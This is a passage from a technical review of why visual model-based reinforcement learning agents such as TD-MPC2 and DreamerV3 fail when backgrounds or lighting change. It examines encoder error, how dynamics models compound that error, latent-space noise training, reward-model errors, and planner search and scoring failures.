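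*Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares the problem to ordinary supervised learning, where many functions fit the data but few capture the mechanism behind it. Maes and colleagues similarly argue that testing a world model close to its training distribution makes it hard to tell whether the model has learned reusable dynamics or correlations that happen to hold in its data.

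### What later work has added

LeWM and PLDM, the planners that failed on recoloured Push-T scenes, are joint embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn by predicting latent states instead of pixels. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) tested JEPAs on videos of a moving dot with noise in the background. They located the dot at least as well as a model that reconstructs pixels when the noise changed at every step, but failed when the noise stayed fixed.

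A fixed pattern is the easiest thing in a video to predict, so an encoder that records it and ignores the dot can have a very low prediction error. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced this failure with the dot and in films of a real pendulum. Both of their models were trained contrastively, by moving a prediction towards the latent state of the true next frame and away from those of other frames. When the other frames came from different videos, the fixed noise was enough to tell them apart, and the error in estimating the dot's position rose towards that of random guessing as the noise grew stronger. But when the other frames came from the same video, the noise no longer distinguished them and the models recovered the true variables.

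This result doesn't apply directly to TD-MPC2, because the models in these experiments had no rewards, whereas TD-MPC2's reward and value terms favour features that matter for the task. The noise also differed from video to video, so these experiments belong with those that train with distractors present. They do show that latent prediction error can be low even when the encoder doesn't capture the moving object at all.

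Lyu, Wan and colleagues (2024) studied how an error in the latent state turns into lost reward. In *Understanding What Affects the Generalization Gap in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, they derived upper bounds on the gap between training and test returns. They concluded that the most important factor is the distance between an image's latent state and the latent state of the same image with distractors added. In the toy example, that distance is 1 for every state. Their theory covers model-free agents that learn from their current policy's own episodes. The bounds only limit how large the gap can be, and a large shift in the latent state does not reduce reward if the policy ignores the direction of the shift.

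Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, proved an exact statement for policies that choose each action from the current image alone. Let $O_\xi$ be the observation function under visual setting $\xi$. Combining it with the policy $\pi(a \mid o)$ gives a policy over true states,

$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \int \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(do \mid s),$$

and the return of $\pi$ under setting $\xi$ equals the return of $\pi_\xi$ in the underlying task. The toy agent illustrates this. Its policy is "move right until the latent state is 5". On the bright background that becomes "move right until the position is 4", and the lost reward is exactly the difference in return between those two rules. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to DreamerV3, whose memory carries information between steps, or to TD-MPC2, which stacks several frames and starts each plan from the previous one.

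KAGE-Bench is a fast two-dimensional platform game with 34 pairs of training and test settings, each isolating one kind of visual change. Cherepanov and colleagues trained a standard model-free agent on it with PPO, a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The agent's success rate often collapsed when the background changed or when the colour and lighting of the whole picture changed. Changes to the character's appearance did much less harm. This ranking doesn't hold for every task, since recolouring the small pusher in Push-T was nearly as damaging as recolouring the background. Under some KAGE-Bench shifts, the agent kept running forward but no longer finished the level. Its return understated this failure because it includes reward for progress.

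*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CartPole, the task of balancing a pole on a cart, to show what happens when misleading inputs are removed. A standard PPO agent received the four physical variables and eight others that indicated the right action in training but turned to noise in the test. It learned to use the eight as a shortcut. A second agent received only the four physical variables, so it could not learn the shortcut. Nobody can pick out the relevant inputs this way for a camera image, because the background and the robot arrive in the same grid of pixels.

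### Where a visual shift moves the latent state

The toy encoder has one latent number, so a shift can only move it up or down. A real latent state has hundreds of numbers, and an unfamiliar background might move it in any direction. Zelezetsky and colleagues measured which directions the latent state moves in.

The researchers trained a model-free agent in LSP-Env, a simple platform game they created in which the agent earns reward for moving right and pays a small penalty for each jump. The agent's convolutional encoder turns a 64 × 64 image into 256 numbers. After training, they froze the encoder and collected two sets of latent states. In the training set, the agent's position and the terrain varied but the look of the scene did not. In the test set, they held position and terrain fixed and varied only the look, by replacing the background, adding moving distractors that resemble the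 agent, or changing the agent's appearance.

To compare the two sets they used principal component analysis. Applied to the training latents, it finds the direction $v_1$ in which they vary most, then the direction $v_2$ at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on, with a variance $\lambda_i$ for each. The first direction alone held about 60% of the training variance, and the first ten held more than 88%. Zelezetsky and colleagues then expressed the test latents in the same coordinates. For each direction they computed how far the mean had moved, $\Delta\mu_i$, and how much the variance had changed, $\Delta\lambda_i$. The share of the mean shift that falls on the ten leading directions is

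$$E_\mu^{10} = \frac{\sum_{i \le 10} (\Delta\mu_i)^2}{\sum_{i} (\Delta\mu_i)^2},$$

and the share of the variance shift has the same form. They repeated the analysis with video backgrounds on two Control Suite tasks, and with DINOv2, the frozen pre-trained encoder that DINO-WM also uses:

| Encoder | Images | Mean shift in top ten | Variance shift in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-trained | LSP-Env, new background | 87.5% | nearly all |
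| Task-trained | LSP-Env, distractors | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Task-trained | LSP-Env, new agent appearance | 85.2% | 99.4% |
| Task-trained | Control Suite, video | 94–98% | about 100% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | Robosuite door, video | similarly concentrated | about 99% |
| Frozen DINOv2 | Control Suite, mild video | not given | 94–98% |

The new images mostly moved the latent states along directions already used heavily during training, and did not add important new ones. Zelezetsky and colleagues checked this by fitting separate principal components to the test latents. The leading directions lined up almost perfectly with those from training.

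They also measured how much each kind of change contributed to the difference between the two distributions. Over the ten leading directions, 67% of the difference came from the mean, 7% from the variance and about 25% from the shape of the distribution. The mix varied by direction. For example, the first direction changed mostly in its mean, while the sixth mostly spread out, with its variance rising by a factor of about 1.4.

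The toy encoder fails this way because its background error moves the latent state along the axis that represents position, so the agent cannot tell a brighter background from a step to the right. Zelezetsky and colleagues point out that principal components don't separate task information from scenery, and a leading component may carry both. A displaced latent state may then look like an ordinary but incorrect state, or it may fall outside the states the policy was trained on.

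The LSP-Env percentages probably overstate the case, however. The training set mixes many positions and terrains, while the test set has only one of each. Its mean would therefore differ and its spread would be smaller even if the scene looked the same. The spread would shrink mainly in the directions with the most variance, and squaring the differences gives those directions still more weight. A better baseline would be the same fixed position and terrain in their original colours. Zelezetsky and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the fixed state probably makes the test variance too low.

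For DINOv2, the pattern holds only for mild to moderate shifts. Under stronger video backgrounds, more of its variation fell outside its ten leading directions, while the task-trained encoders' variation stayed closer to their own leading directions. This doesn't necessarily make DINOv2 worse for control, because a displacement in an unused direction may do less harm than one along the direction that represents position. These measurements don't include the effect of such displacements on returns.

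### Adding noise along the leading directions

If shifts mostly follow a few known directions, an agent can practise being displaced along them. Zelezetsky and colleagues call their method Latent Space Perturbation. At regular intervals during training, the agent fits principal components to its recent latent states. At each policy update it then replaces the latent state $z$ with

$$\hat{z} = z + \sum_{i=1}^{q} p_i \sqrt{\lambda_i}\, \varepsilon_i v_i,$$

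where $\varepsilon_i$ is a random draw from a standard bell curve and $p_i$ sets the strength. With $p_i = 0.9$, the noise along direction $i$ has 0.9 times the standard deviation of the training latents in that direction. The number of directions $q$ was four in LSP-Env and only one in the other benchmarks. The agent never trains on altered images, and the noise affects only the policy's input. It slowed training by about 9%.

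In LSP-Env, the method raised the peak average return under shift by up to 20%, and a maximum strength of about 0.9 worked best. Adding ordinary random noise to all 256 numbers made the agent perform worse than adding none. Zelezetsky and colleagues take this as evidence that the directions matter. But their comparison doesn't fully isolate direction, because they did not scale the ordinary noise to the spread of the latent states.

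Procgen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels. PPO with the added noise had a higher final reward than plain PPO on all five games tested, and a smaller gap between training and test levels. Results against eight other methods were mixed. It had the highest final reward on Bigfish, was slightly ahead on Dodgeball, was about level with the best rival on Plunder and was competitive on Jumper, but a method called CTRL clearly beat it on Heist. These rankings come from learning curves, without a table of final scores or significance tests. Zelezetsky and colleagues also report the best noise setting for each game, so tuning may explain some of the advantage. New Procgen levels change the layout as well as the look, so the gains don't come purely from handling visual changes.

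The RL-ViGen experiments used SAC, a model-free algorithm for continuous actions, on two Robosuite tasks. In door opening, the average reward after about 520,000 steps was near 20 with the noise and roughly 13 without it. In lifting, plain SAC's performance on the altered images peaked early and then declined, while the version with noise did substantially better.

The noise makes the policy tolerate an error without correcting it, because the noise has no preferred sign, whereas a given new background shifts the latent state in one direction and the policy has no information about which. The toy agent would still tend to stop short of its target. An error of that size hardly matters in a game where the right action is nearly always to run forward. The Procgen results may reflect the same limit, though five games are too few to establish a rule. When Zelezetsky and colleagues pushed latent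 states along the leading direction, the policy for Heist changed several times more than the policies for the other four games, and Heist was one of the two games that did best with the weakest noise.

The method also depends on the shift staying within the leading directions. Inverting all the colours, or changing the background, distractors and agent together, moved the latent states partly outside those directions. The agent with noise still beat plain SAC, but by a smaller margin.

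### Policies without a world model

None of the agents in the Latent Space Perturbation study has a world model. Their latent state goes only into a policy or a value function. In TD-MPC2, the latent state also goes into the dynamics model and the reward model, and the dynamics model could shrink or enlarge a displacement in that state. Training only the policy to tolerate displaced states would leave the dynamics and reward models unchanged.

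The latent states also have a different form. TD-MPC2 divides its latent vector into groups and applies a softmax to each, so the numbers in each group are positive and add up to 1. This limits how far any image can move the latent state, but an unfamiliar image can still produce the code for the wrong posture. Adding Gaussian noise would break this format, and it would also break the format of DreamerV3's discrete codes. A version of the method for either agent would have to add the noise before the step that produces the format, or perturb the codes another way. Researchers would first have to show that a new background moves these latent states along their leading training directions. The results for PPO and SAC make this plausible but do not show it.

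## Does the dynamics model make the encoder's error worse?

Park and colleagues blame TD-MPC2's fragility on what they call a two-level vulnerability. First, the shifted image moves the encoder's output away from the latent states the agent encountered in training. The dynamics model then carries this error through the rollout, where they argue it compounds until the planner is comparing futures that won't happen.

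*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) similarly argues that later stages propagate and amplify a corrupted encoding, in this case in a larger world model trained on 200 tasks. In one example, the model receives an image of an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from training. Every rollout then takes place in the wrong maze. Even a perfect dynamics model, which wouldn't amplify the error, would fail here.

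A TD-MPC2 rollout has to carry the encoder's error forward because it receives no new images along the way. Whether it also enlarges the error depends on how the dynamics model changes small differences between latent states.

### A bound on the error

Suppose the same true state is rendered as both a clean image and a shifted one, and the same actions are applied in both cases. Let $z_k$ be the encoder's output for the clean image $k$ steps later, and let $\tilde{z}_k$ be the $k$-th latent state of the dynamics model's rollout from the shifted image. The error after $k$ steps is $e_k = \|\tilde{z}_k - z_k\|$, so $e_0$ is the encoder's own error.

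The bound needs two assumptions about the dynamics model $d$. It never stretches the difference between two latent states by more than a factor $L$:

$$\|d(z, a) - d(z', a)\| \le L\,\|z - z'\|.$$

And when it starts from the clean latent state $z_k$, its prediction of $z_{k+1}$ is wrong by at most $\varepsilon$. Adding and subtracting $d(z_k, a_k)$ then gives

$$e_{k+1} \le \|d(\tilde{z}_k, a_k) - d(z_k, a_k)\| + \|d(z_k, a_k) - z_{k+1}\| \le L\,e_k + \varepsilon,$$

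and repeating this $h$ times gives

$$e_h \le L^h e_0 + \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{h-1}).$$

The result is a standard one, and Bhand and Joshi (2026), in *Multi-Horizon Consistency as Geometry*, prove a version of it by induction. Starting from an encoder error of 1, it gives these limits:

| $L$ | 3 steps, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 10 steps, $\varepsilon = 0$ | 3 steps, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
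| 1.2 | 1.73 | 6.19 | 2.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

When $L$ is below 1, the encoder's error shrinks toward zero, and the contribution of the model's own errors levels off at $\varepsilon/(1-L)$. With $L = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that level is 1, which is why the bound in the bottom right corner hasn't changed.

These are upper limits, and the real error may be much smaller, because $L$ describes the worst pair of latent states and the worst direction. But $L$ also has to cover pairs in which one state is unfamiliar. Training on clean images does little to constrain how the dynamics model behaves on unfamiliar states, so a value of $L$ measured on clean latent states could be too low.

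Even a small error can be harmful. The toy agent that read a bright background as a step to the right had a dynamics model with $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0$. Its error stayed at 1 throughout the rollout, but the agent stopped in the wrong place.

### How much real dynamics models stretch differences

Bhand and Joshi estimated how much the dynamics model stretches the distance between two latent states. They took pairs of states from held-out data, rolled both forward for 20 steps with the same actions, and divided the final distance by the initial one. In models trained without an extra multi-step consistency loss, the 95th percentile of this ratio was about 2.5 for a pendulum, 3.0 for CartPole and 1.4 for the Control Suite's cart-and-pole swing-up task.

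If the stretching is even across the 20 steps, these ratios correspond to a factor of 1.02 to 1.06 per step. A three-step rollout would then enlarge a difference by 5% to 18%, which is unlikely to explain a collapse like TD-MPC2's under video backgrounds unless the encoder's error was already large.

*OmniNWM* (2025), which presents a world model for driving, reports a wider range. It adds random noise to the model's input and compares the size of the resulting change in the output with the size of the noise. The average factor was about 1.08 for the ordinary model and 0.94 for a version trained with noise. Over three steps, the change would grow by 26% in the ordinary model and shrink by 17% in the noise-trained one.

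Neither study used TD-MPC2 or DreamerV3, and neither measured how a new background displaces the latent state. A change in the images could move that state in a direction that the dynamics model amplifies far more than it amplifies random noise or the difference between two ordinary states.

A smaller $L$ isn't necessarily better for control, either. On the pendulum, Bhand and Joshi's consistency loss reduced the 20-step ratio from 2.5 to 1.7, but the average return of a simple planner fell from −713 to −756. With only three training runs per setting, the decline may not be real, but the return didn't improve. A dynamics model that gave the same output for every input would have $L = 0$ and be useless for planning.

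The model's own error, $\varepsilon$, can also be large on valid inputs. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) searched for starting conditions and actions that made LeWM's predictions fail. In one case from a two-room navigation task, the error in the agent's predicted future position rose from 13 to 89 pixels. The error of the probe that reads positions from latent states rose only from 1.1 to 1.7 pixels, so the probe cannot explain most of the increase. Bad rollouts under a visual shift could therefore come from model error that existed before the images changed.

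### Short plans, bounded states and replanning

TD-MPC2's design leaves little room for errors to compound. It plans only three steps ahead, and predictions on familiar images can stay accurate for much longer than that. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) compares a latent world model's rollouts with the encoder's output for the real later frames. After one planner step, which covers five environment steps, the error was 6.6% of the error from assuming that nothing moves. After 15 planner steps it was 18.9%. (The raw error probably grew faster than these percentages, because assuming that nothing moves also becomes less accurate with time.)

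The softmax groups in TD-MPC2's latent states also limit the error, because two latent states with $G$ groups are at most $\sqrt{2G}$ apart. If the encoder's error is already close to that limit before the first prediction, the dynamics model can add little to it.

The third protection is replanning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists returning to observed evidence at intervals as one remedy for compounding error. TD-MPC2 does this at every step because it replans after each action. It discards the old rollout, along with any error that built up in the imagined second and third steps.

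Under a visual shift, however, the new evidence is also wrong. The encoder makes the full error again on each new image, and a fixed background may displace the latent state in much the same direction every time. The toy agent would still stop at 4 instead of 5 even if it encoded a new image after every move. Replanning removes prediction errors but not errors that come from the camera image. The Push-T planners that Maes and colleagues tested had less protection against either kind of error, because they carried out 25 steps before encoding another image.

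All of TD-MPC2's candidate action sequences start from the same displaced latent state, and this shared displacement may or may not change which sequence the planner chooses. For each starting state, *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) compares 300 candidate sequences and splits the error in their predicted endpoints into a part common to all candidates and a part that differs between them.

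The common part made up most of the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, however, correcting only the differences between candidates improved their ranking more than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. The study did not change the images, but it shows why the size of $e_h$ alone may be a poor measure of the harm. A displaced starting point could do serious harm if the dynamics model responded differently to the actions from there, but fairly little if every candidate shifted with it. This fits the Push-T result that prediction error barely distinguished successful plans from failed ones.

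### DreamerV3's error lasts in memory

DreamerV3 doesn't plan at test time, so its error carries over through its memory rather than through the imagined steps of a plan. The shifted image changes the posterior, and the wrong codes drawn from it go into the memory. The next posterior then depends on both that memory and another shifted image. Park and colleagues describe this as sensitivity through recurrence across environment steps.

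A similar bound applies. Suppose the same network processes clean and shifted images of the same episode with the same actions. Let $u_t$ be the resulting error in the memory, and let each shifted image add an error of up to $\delta$ to the codes. If the memory's error can also enter the codes, multiplied by at most $M$, then the error in the codes is at most $M u_t + \delta$. If the memory update stretches errors in the old memory and in the codes by at most $A$ and $B$, then

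$$u_{t+1} \le (A + BM)\,u_t + B\delta.$$

In a TD-MPC2 rollout the encoder's error enters once, at the start. Here it enters at every step, and the recursion runs for the whole episode. With $A + BM = 0.9$ and $B\delta = 0.1$, the limit on the memory's error is 0.27 after three steps and 0.65 after ten, and it approaches 1 after that. If the images return to normal, the remaining error shrinks by a tenth per step. (Discrete codes make this a rough description, since a small change in the image may leave every code as it was or flip one completely.)

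A brief disturbance, such as a passing light, could therefore affect DreamerV3 after the light has gone, whereas TD-MPC2 keeps only a few recent frames. DreamerV3's memory can also help, because it holds information about the walker's posture from before the light arrived. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger, and Park and colleagues report DreamerV3's returns under shift but not the error in its memory.

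DreamerV3 trains its actor on long rollouts of 16 steps. When all training images are clean, those rollouts start from clean latent states, so a shift that appears only at test time cannot compound in them.

*Towards Unraveling and Improving Generalization in World Models* (Fang, Du et al., 2025) analyses how an encoder error at the start of a rollout spreads through a Dreamer-type recurrent world model that uses Gaussian codes instead of discrete ones. For small errors, the paper's bound on the divergence depends on the size of the error and the length of the rollout, and exponentially on the norms of the model's Jacobians. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, and its norm measures how strongly the model stretches small differences around a given state, much like a local version of $L$.

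They then added a penalty on this norm to the dynamics model's training loss and tested the agents on altered images of the walker. The returns below are averages over five trials:

| Images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 967 | 967 |
| Noise over the whole image, variance 0.35 | 616 | 742 |
| Noise over the whole image, variance 0.5 | 333 | 619 |
| Noise over 75% of the image | 447 | 685 |
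| Rotated by 20° | 392 | 424 |
| Rotated by 30° | 198 | 226 |

The penalty made no difference on clean images but helped a lot on noisy ones, as we would expect if the dynamics model had been amplifying the encoder's error. It helped much less on rotated images of the walker, though for a four-legged body it raised the return at a 30° rotation from 389 to 611.

In another test, Fang and colleagues added random errors directly to the walker's latent states during training. After 600,000 steps, the agent with the penalty reached a return of 966, while the agent without it reached only 43. Because they controlled the source of the error, this is stronger evidence that the dynamics model's sensitivity matters. But the test measured how well the agents learned with errors present, and a zero-shot test introduces the error only after learning has finished.

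The results on noisy images are incomplete in a different way, because they don't show whether the penalty made the initial error smaller or made it grow more slowly. The encoder trains together with the dynamics model, so the penalty may have changed the encoder as well. Only the returns are available, and either effect could improve them.

### Plots of rollouts and tests of longer horizons

Park and colleagues examined rollouts from the world models of TD-MPC2, Dr. G and VIGOR on the walking task. VIGOR is their version of TD-MPC2 with added augmentation and consistency losses. They started the models from the same situation, with the original images and with easy and hard shifts. They then plotted the predicted latent states in two dimensions with UMAP, a method designed to keep close neighbours together when it reduces the number of dimensions.

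When the background colour, background video or light colour changed, VIGOR's rollouts stayed close together in the plots. TD-MPC2 and Dr. G had rollouts that started from scattered points or drifted apart, and their returns dropped. The scattered starting points are fair evidence of an encoder error, since the dynamics model has not yet made any predictions.

The drift is harder to interpret. UMAP does not preserve distances, so a gap that doubles in the plot may have stayed the same or shrunk in the 512-dimensional latent state. Also, if each rollout follows the actions the agent prefers, a displaced state leads to different actions, and the rollouts will separate even when $L$ is below 1.

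Park and colleagues also plotted versions of VIGOR with one loss removed. Without the encoder-level loss, the starting points moved apart but the rollouts were fairly compact. Without the dynamics-level loss, the starting points were partly clustered and the rollouts diverged. This last plot is the most suggestive because it shows rollouts separating after starting near one another. Removing the dynamics-level loss also reduced return more than removing the encoder-level loss did. But the plot has the same problem with distances, and it comes from a modified agent trained on altered images, not the TD-MPC2 agent that failed.

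If errors compound, longer plans should perform worse. Park and colleagues trained VIGOR with horizons of 3, 5 and 10 steps on finger spinning and door opening. The longer horizons slowed learning, but the final returns were similar. The researchers attribute the slower learning to compounding prediction errors and conclude that their consistency losses limit those errors.

But these are training curves, recorded in the clean environment, so they don't show what happens to a displaced latent state. There is also a simpler explanation for the slower learning. A ten-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a three-step plan, and the planner has to search that larger space with the same number of samples. A better test would take one trained TD-MPC2 agent, vary only the planning horizon, and compare its returns on clean and shifted images. If the dynamics model compounds the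 encoder's error, the gap between them should widen as the horizon grows.

*JEPA-Bisim* (2026) comes closer. It tests a planner that moves a point through a maze under three background conditions. Extending the planning horizon from 5 to 10 steps raised the success rate from 0.78, 0.80 and 0.76 to 0.88 in all three, so longer rollouts helped just as much when the background had changed. But the planner used a learned representation meant to ignore such changes, and its success rates were already nearly equal at the shorter horizon, so there may have been very little encoder error for the dynamics model to amplify.

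### The nearest thing to a direct measurement

None of these studies tracks the distance between clean and shifted rollouts step by step. The closest measurement involves encoder error caused by compressing the model rather than by changing the images. In *Rethinking Planning Recovery in Quantized Latent World Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) stored the weights of several planners at four-bit precision to save memory, which distorts the outputs of both the encoder and the dynamics model. On Push-T, this reduced LeWM's success rate only from 85.3% to 82.3%, but it reduced that of another planner, C-JEPA, from 85.0% to 37.7%.

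To find out why the models differed so much, Li and colleagues studied the error separately from the planner's response to it. They measured the distortions that quantization produced, then injected errors of the same kind into fixed world models, at the output of either the encoder or the dynamics model. How often planning succeeded depended on the error's location and distribution as well as its size. Models that performed well when quantized were sometimes more sensitive to injected errors than models that performed badly. They performed well because quantization produced only small errors in them.

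The same procedure would work for a changed background. For TD-MPC2, researchers could encode a clean and a recoloured image of the same state, apply the same three actions to both, and record the distances $e_0$ to $e_3$ in the full latent space. They could then inject the measured displacement $e_0$ into an agent that sees only clean images. If the agent's return falls as far as it does under the real shift, and $e_3$ is no larger than $e_0$, the dynamics model is passing on the encoder's error without making it worse.

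## Are the reward model, value function or planner at fault?

An encoder error does harm only when it changes the agent's actions. In TD-MPC2, it can change them through the reward model, the value function or the policy network that suggests some of the candidate plans, whether or not the dynamics model enlarges the error. DreamerV3 doesn't use its reward model or critic to choose actions, so these could be at fault only through their effect on the actor during training.

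### Frozen encoders and reward errors

*The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides the main evidence for blaming the reward model. Schneider and colleagues compared encoders inside two agents, DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2. One version of each agent learned its encoder from scratch, and the others used frozen encoders, including DINOv2, CLIP (trained to match images with captions), VC-1 (trained to fill in hidden parts of images) and autoencoders the researchers had trained on images from the tasks.

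The researchers used ten tasks: five from the Control Suite, four for a robot arm in a simulator called ManiSkill2, and one in which the agent walks through rooms and picks up objects. The agents trained on 80% of the possible variations in each task and were tested on the other 20%. In two of the robot-arm tasks, the held-out variations were new combinations of objects and positions, so those two tasks measure more than a visual shift. The researchers ran DreamerV3 with six random seeds for most combinations of encoder and task. TD-MPC2 takes a lot of compute, so they ran it only on the Control Suite, with four seeds and fewer encoders.

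On the held-out variations, the encoder learned from scratch did better on average than every frozen encoder, most clearly on the Control Suite. VC-1 was the only frozen encoder that performed well across domains. The autoencoders were pre-trained on the right kind of images and still did worse than the encoder learned from scratch, so unfamiliar pre-training data can't fully explain the frozen encoders' weaker results. Among the frozen encoders, diverse pre-training data and a transformer architecture were associated with better results under shift, while training on captions made little difference.

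To find out why, Schneider and colleagues trained agents on an eleventh task, swinging up a pendulum, and measured their prediction errors on 200 recorded trajectories. The reward error was the absolute difference between predicted and actual reward. For TD-MPC2, the dynamics error was the squared distance between predicted and encoded latent states. For DreamerV3, it was the KL divergence between prior and posterior, averaged over both directions. Agents with lower reward errors tended to perform better on the main tasks (r = −0.66, p = 0.004), while dynamics error correlated only weakly with performance (r = −0.22, p = 0.4).

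They suggest that because pre-training involves no rewards, a frozen encoder may discard details that the reward depends on. Plots of the latent states fit this explanation. Pendulum states with similar rewards lay close together when the encoder was learned from scratch, but many frozen encoders mixed them with states that had different rewards.

### What the correlation leaves open

The correlation is across encoders, not between one agent's results before and after its images change. An encoder that leads to poor reward predictions would hurt an agent's performance on familiar images too, and an agent can perform badly on both kinds of image even if the shift did no harm. To link the reward model to the drop in performance, researchers would have to measure one agent's reward error on training images and on shifted images, then check whether the increase in error goes with the drop in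 return. The reward errors also come from a single pendulum task, while the performance figures come from other tasks.

Even if bad reward predictions cause bad performance, the encoder may be at fault. If it leaves the pendulum's angle out of the latent state, no reward model can accurately predict the reward from that state.

The weak correlation also doesn't rule out the dynamics model as a cause. Reward errors have the same unit for every agent, but dynamics errors are measured in each encoder's own latent space. If an encoder's output hardly varies, its dynamics error will be small whatever the model has learned. Errors measured as squared distances also can't be compared with those measured as KL divergences. These differences add noise to the measured dynamics error, which weakens any correlation with it.

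The sample is also small. The two p-values match those expected from about 17 data points, presumably one per combination of agent and encoder. With that many points, the 95% confidence intervals run from roughly −0.87 to −0.26 for reward error and from −0.63 to 0.29 for dynamics error, so they overlap widely. The pattern also has at least one exception, a frozen encoder trained to segment images, which had low reward errors but did not perform well.

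The correlation is a good reason to check that a frozen encoder keeps reward information, but it is weak evidence about what fails when the background changes.

### Searching and scoring

A planner can choose badly because it never evaluates a good plan, or because it evaluates many plans and ranks a bad one first. More search may fix the first problem but not the second. The planner studies that separate these failures all use unaltered images, so they show how planners fail without a visual shift.

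In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested planners that score each candidate action sequence by the distance in latent space between its predicted outcome and a goal image. They cut the tasks out of recorded demonstrations, so they knew one action sequence that solved each task. After each failure, they computed this distance for the known solution. If it was smaller than the distance for every candidate the planner had tried, they counted a search failure, because the planner would have picked the solution if it had tried it. Otherwise they counted a scoring failure.

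On Push-T, 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures were search failures, as were 23 of the 28 for JEPA-WM, a similar planner that also uses frozen DINOv2 features. Testing four times as many candidates raised DINO-WM's successes from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, all 67 of DINO-WM's failures were scoring failures, and the larger search changed its successes from 45 to 43 out of 112.

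To locate the scoring problem, the researchers then applied the same cost to the frames the simulator actually reached instead of the predicted ones. A success had a lower cost than a failure about 94% of the time on real outcomes, but only 54% of the time on predicted outcomes, which is close to chance. The encoder and the distance were therefore good enough to recognise success on these tasks, and the predictions misled the planner.

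Jia and colleagues write the cost of a plan $a$ as

$$c(a) = c_{\text{real}}(a) + \epsilon(a),$$

where $c_{\text{real}}$ is the cost of its real outcome and $\epsilon$ is the error due to prediction. Only errors that differ between candidates can change the choice, and they do more damage the more candidates there are, because the planner keeps whichever plan has the most flattering error. If 300 equally good plans had independent, normally distributed errors, the winner would look better than it is by nearly three standard deviations.

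The type of failure depends on the model as well as the task. When Jia and colleagues stored DINO-WM's dynamics model at lower numerical precision and changed nothing else about Push-T, the share of scoring failures rose from 22% at full precision to 80% at six bits and 100% at three. A changed background might have a similar effect. If so, extra search would help a planner on clean images but do little when the background is new.

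A known solution isn't always available, so *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) instead runs a second planner with the same model, cost function and computing budget. If the second planner succeeds where the first failed, the model didn't force that failure. The number of such cases is therefore a lower limit on the number of search errors.

### Perfect predictions, failed plans

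In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) removed prediction error by giving a planner the real simulator on sixteen Meta-World tasks. The planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought the robot's hand and the objects closest to a target state, using their true positions. It succeeded in 92% of attempts when the target was five steps away, but in only 41% when the target was twenty steps away. A learned world model reached 40% at twenty steps, so better predictions would have helped very little at that distance.

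Getting closer to the target does not always mean making progress. A gripper may have to move away from an object to reach the correct side of it, and a planner that evaluates only the first five steps gives that detour a bad score. Rolling out all the way to the target extended the distance over which the dynamics model ranked actions reliably, but making the model 81 times larger did not.

*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* describes a similar case with LeWM in a two-room navigation task. The paper's initial model reached 94% of goals 25 steps away but only 26% of goals 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of that model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals.

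Search can also fail when the predictions are perfect. *IMWM* (2026) gave a planner exact dynamics and the usual limited number of candidates. Its results barely improved, and on one task they got worse. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how quickly this can happen. Suppose the agent has $A$ possible actions, only one of them is ever right, and a single mistake ruins the plan. The chance that $m$ random plans of $n$ steps include a correct one is

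$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{A^n}\right)^m.$$

With ten actions and 1,000 plans, this is about 63% for three steps and one in ten million for ten steps.

TD-MPC2 has some protection against both problems, because its policy network suggests some of the candidates and an accurate value function would give the gripper's detour a good score. But the value function may not be accurate on an unfamiliar image.

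### Overrated plans

Value functions can mislead a planner even on familiar inputs. Chang and colleagues compared TD-MPC2 with MR.Q, an agent that trains a similar dynamics model to improve its latent states but takes its actions directly from a policy network. When they gave MR.Q TD-MPC2's planner, its average score on the Control Suite fell from 0.84 to 0.65, where 1 stands for a return of 1,000.

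The accuracy of the models does not explain why planning hurt MR.Q but helped TD-MPC2. On the walker running task, the predicted value of a plan was off by 12.5 for MR.Q and 12.2 for TD-MPC2, but planning lowered MR.Q's return by 263 and raised TD-MPC2's by 158.

Chang and colleagues trace the damage to how the value function learns. The planner collects the experience, but the value target is computed as if the policy network picks the next action. The two often pick different actions, so the target relies on value estimates for actions that rarely appear in the data. Some of those estimates are too high, and the planner is drawn to them because it searches for high values. When MR.Q used the planner, its value function overestimated returns in nearly every environment. TD-MPC2's overestimates were smaller overall, but still large in several environments where planning hurt its performance.

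To counter overestimation, MRS.Q trains ten value functions and always uses the lowest estimate. With this and a few other changes, it scored 0.81 on the Control Suite, which recovers most of the loss but is still slightly below MR.Q without a planner. The gain was much larger on simulated humanoids with hands, where MRS.Q scored 0.58 against MR.Q's 0.31. Taking the lowest of ten estimates improved TD-MPC2 by only about 0.03 on the Control Suite, so overestimation seems to do it little harm there under normal conditions.

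These agents received joint positions and similar measurements instead of images, so the study did not test visual shift. The same mechanism could matter more when the images change. A new background would give the value function unfamiliar states as well as unfamiliar actions, and the planner would again favour whichever plans the value function overrates. This would be easy to check in TD-MPC2 by comparing the predicted value of the chosen plans with the return that follows, on both clean and shifted images. If the return collapses while the predicted value stays high, the agent is overrating its plans, but if both collapse, the failure has another cause.

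### Replacing one component at a time

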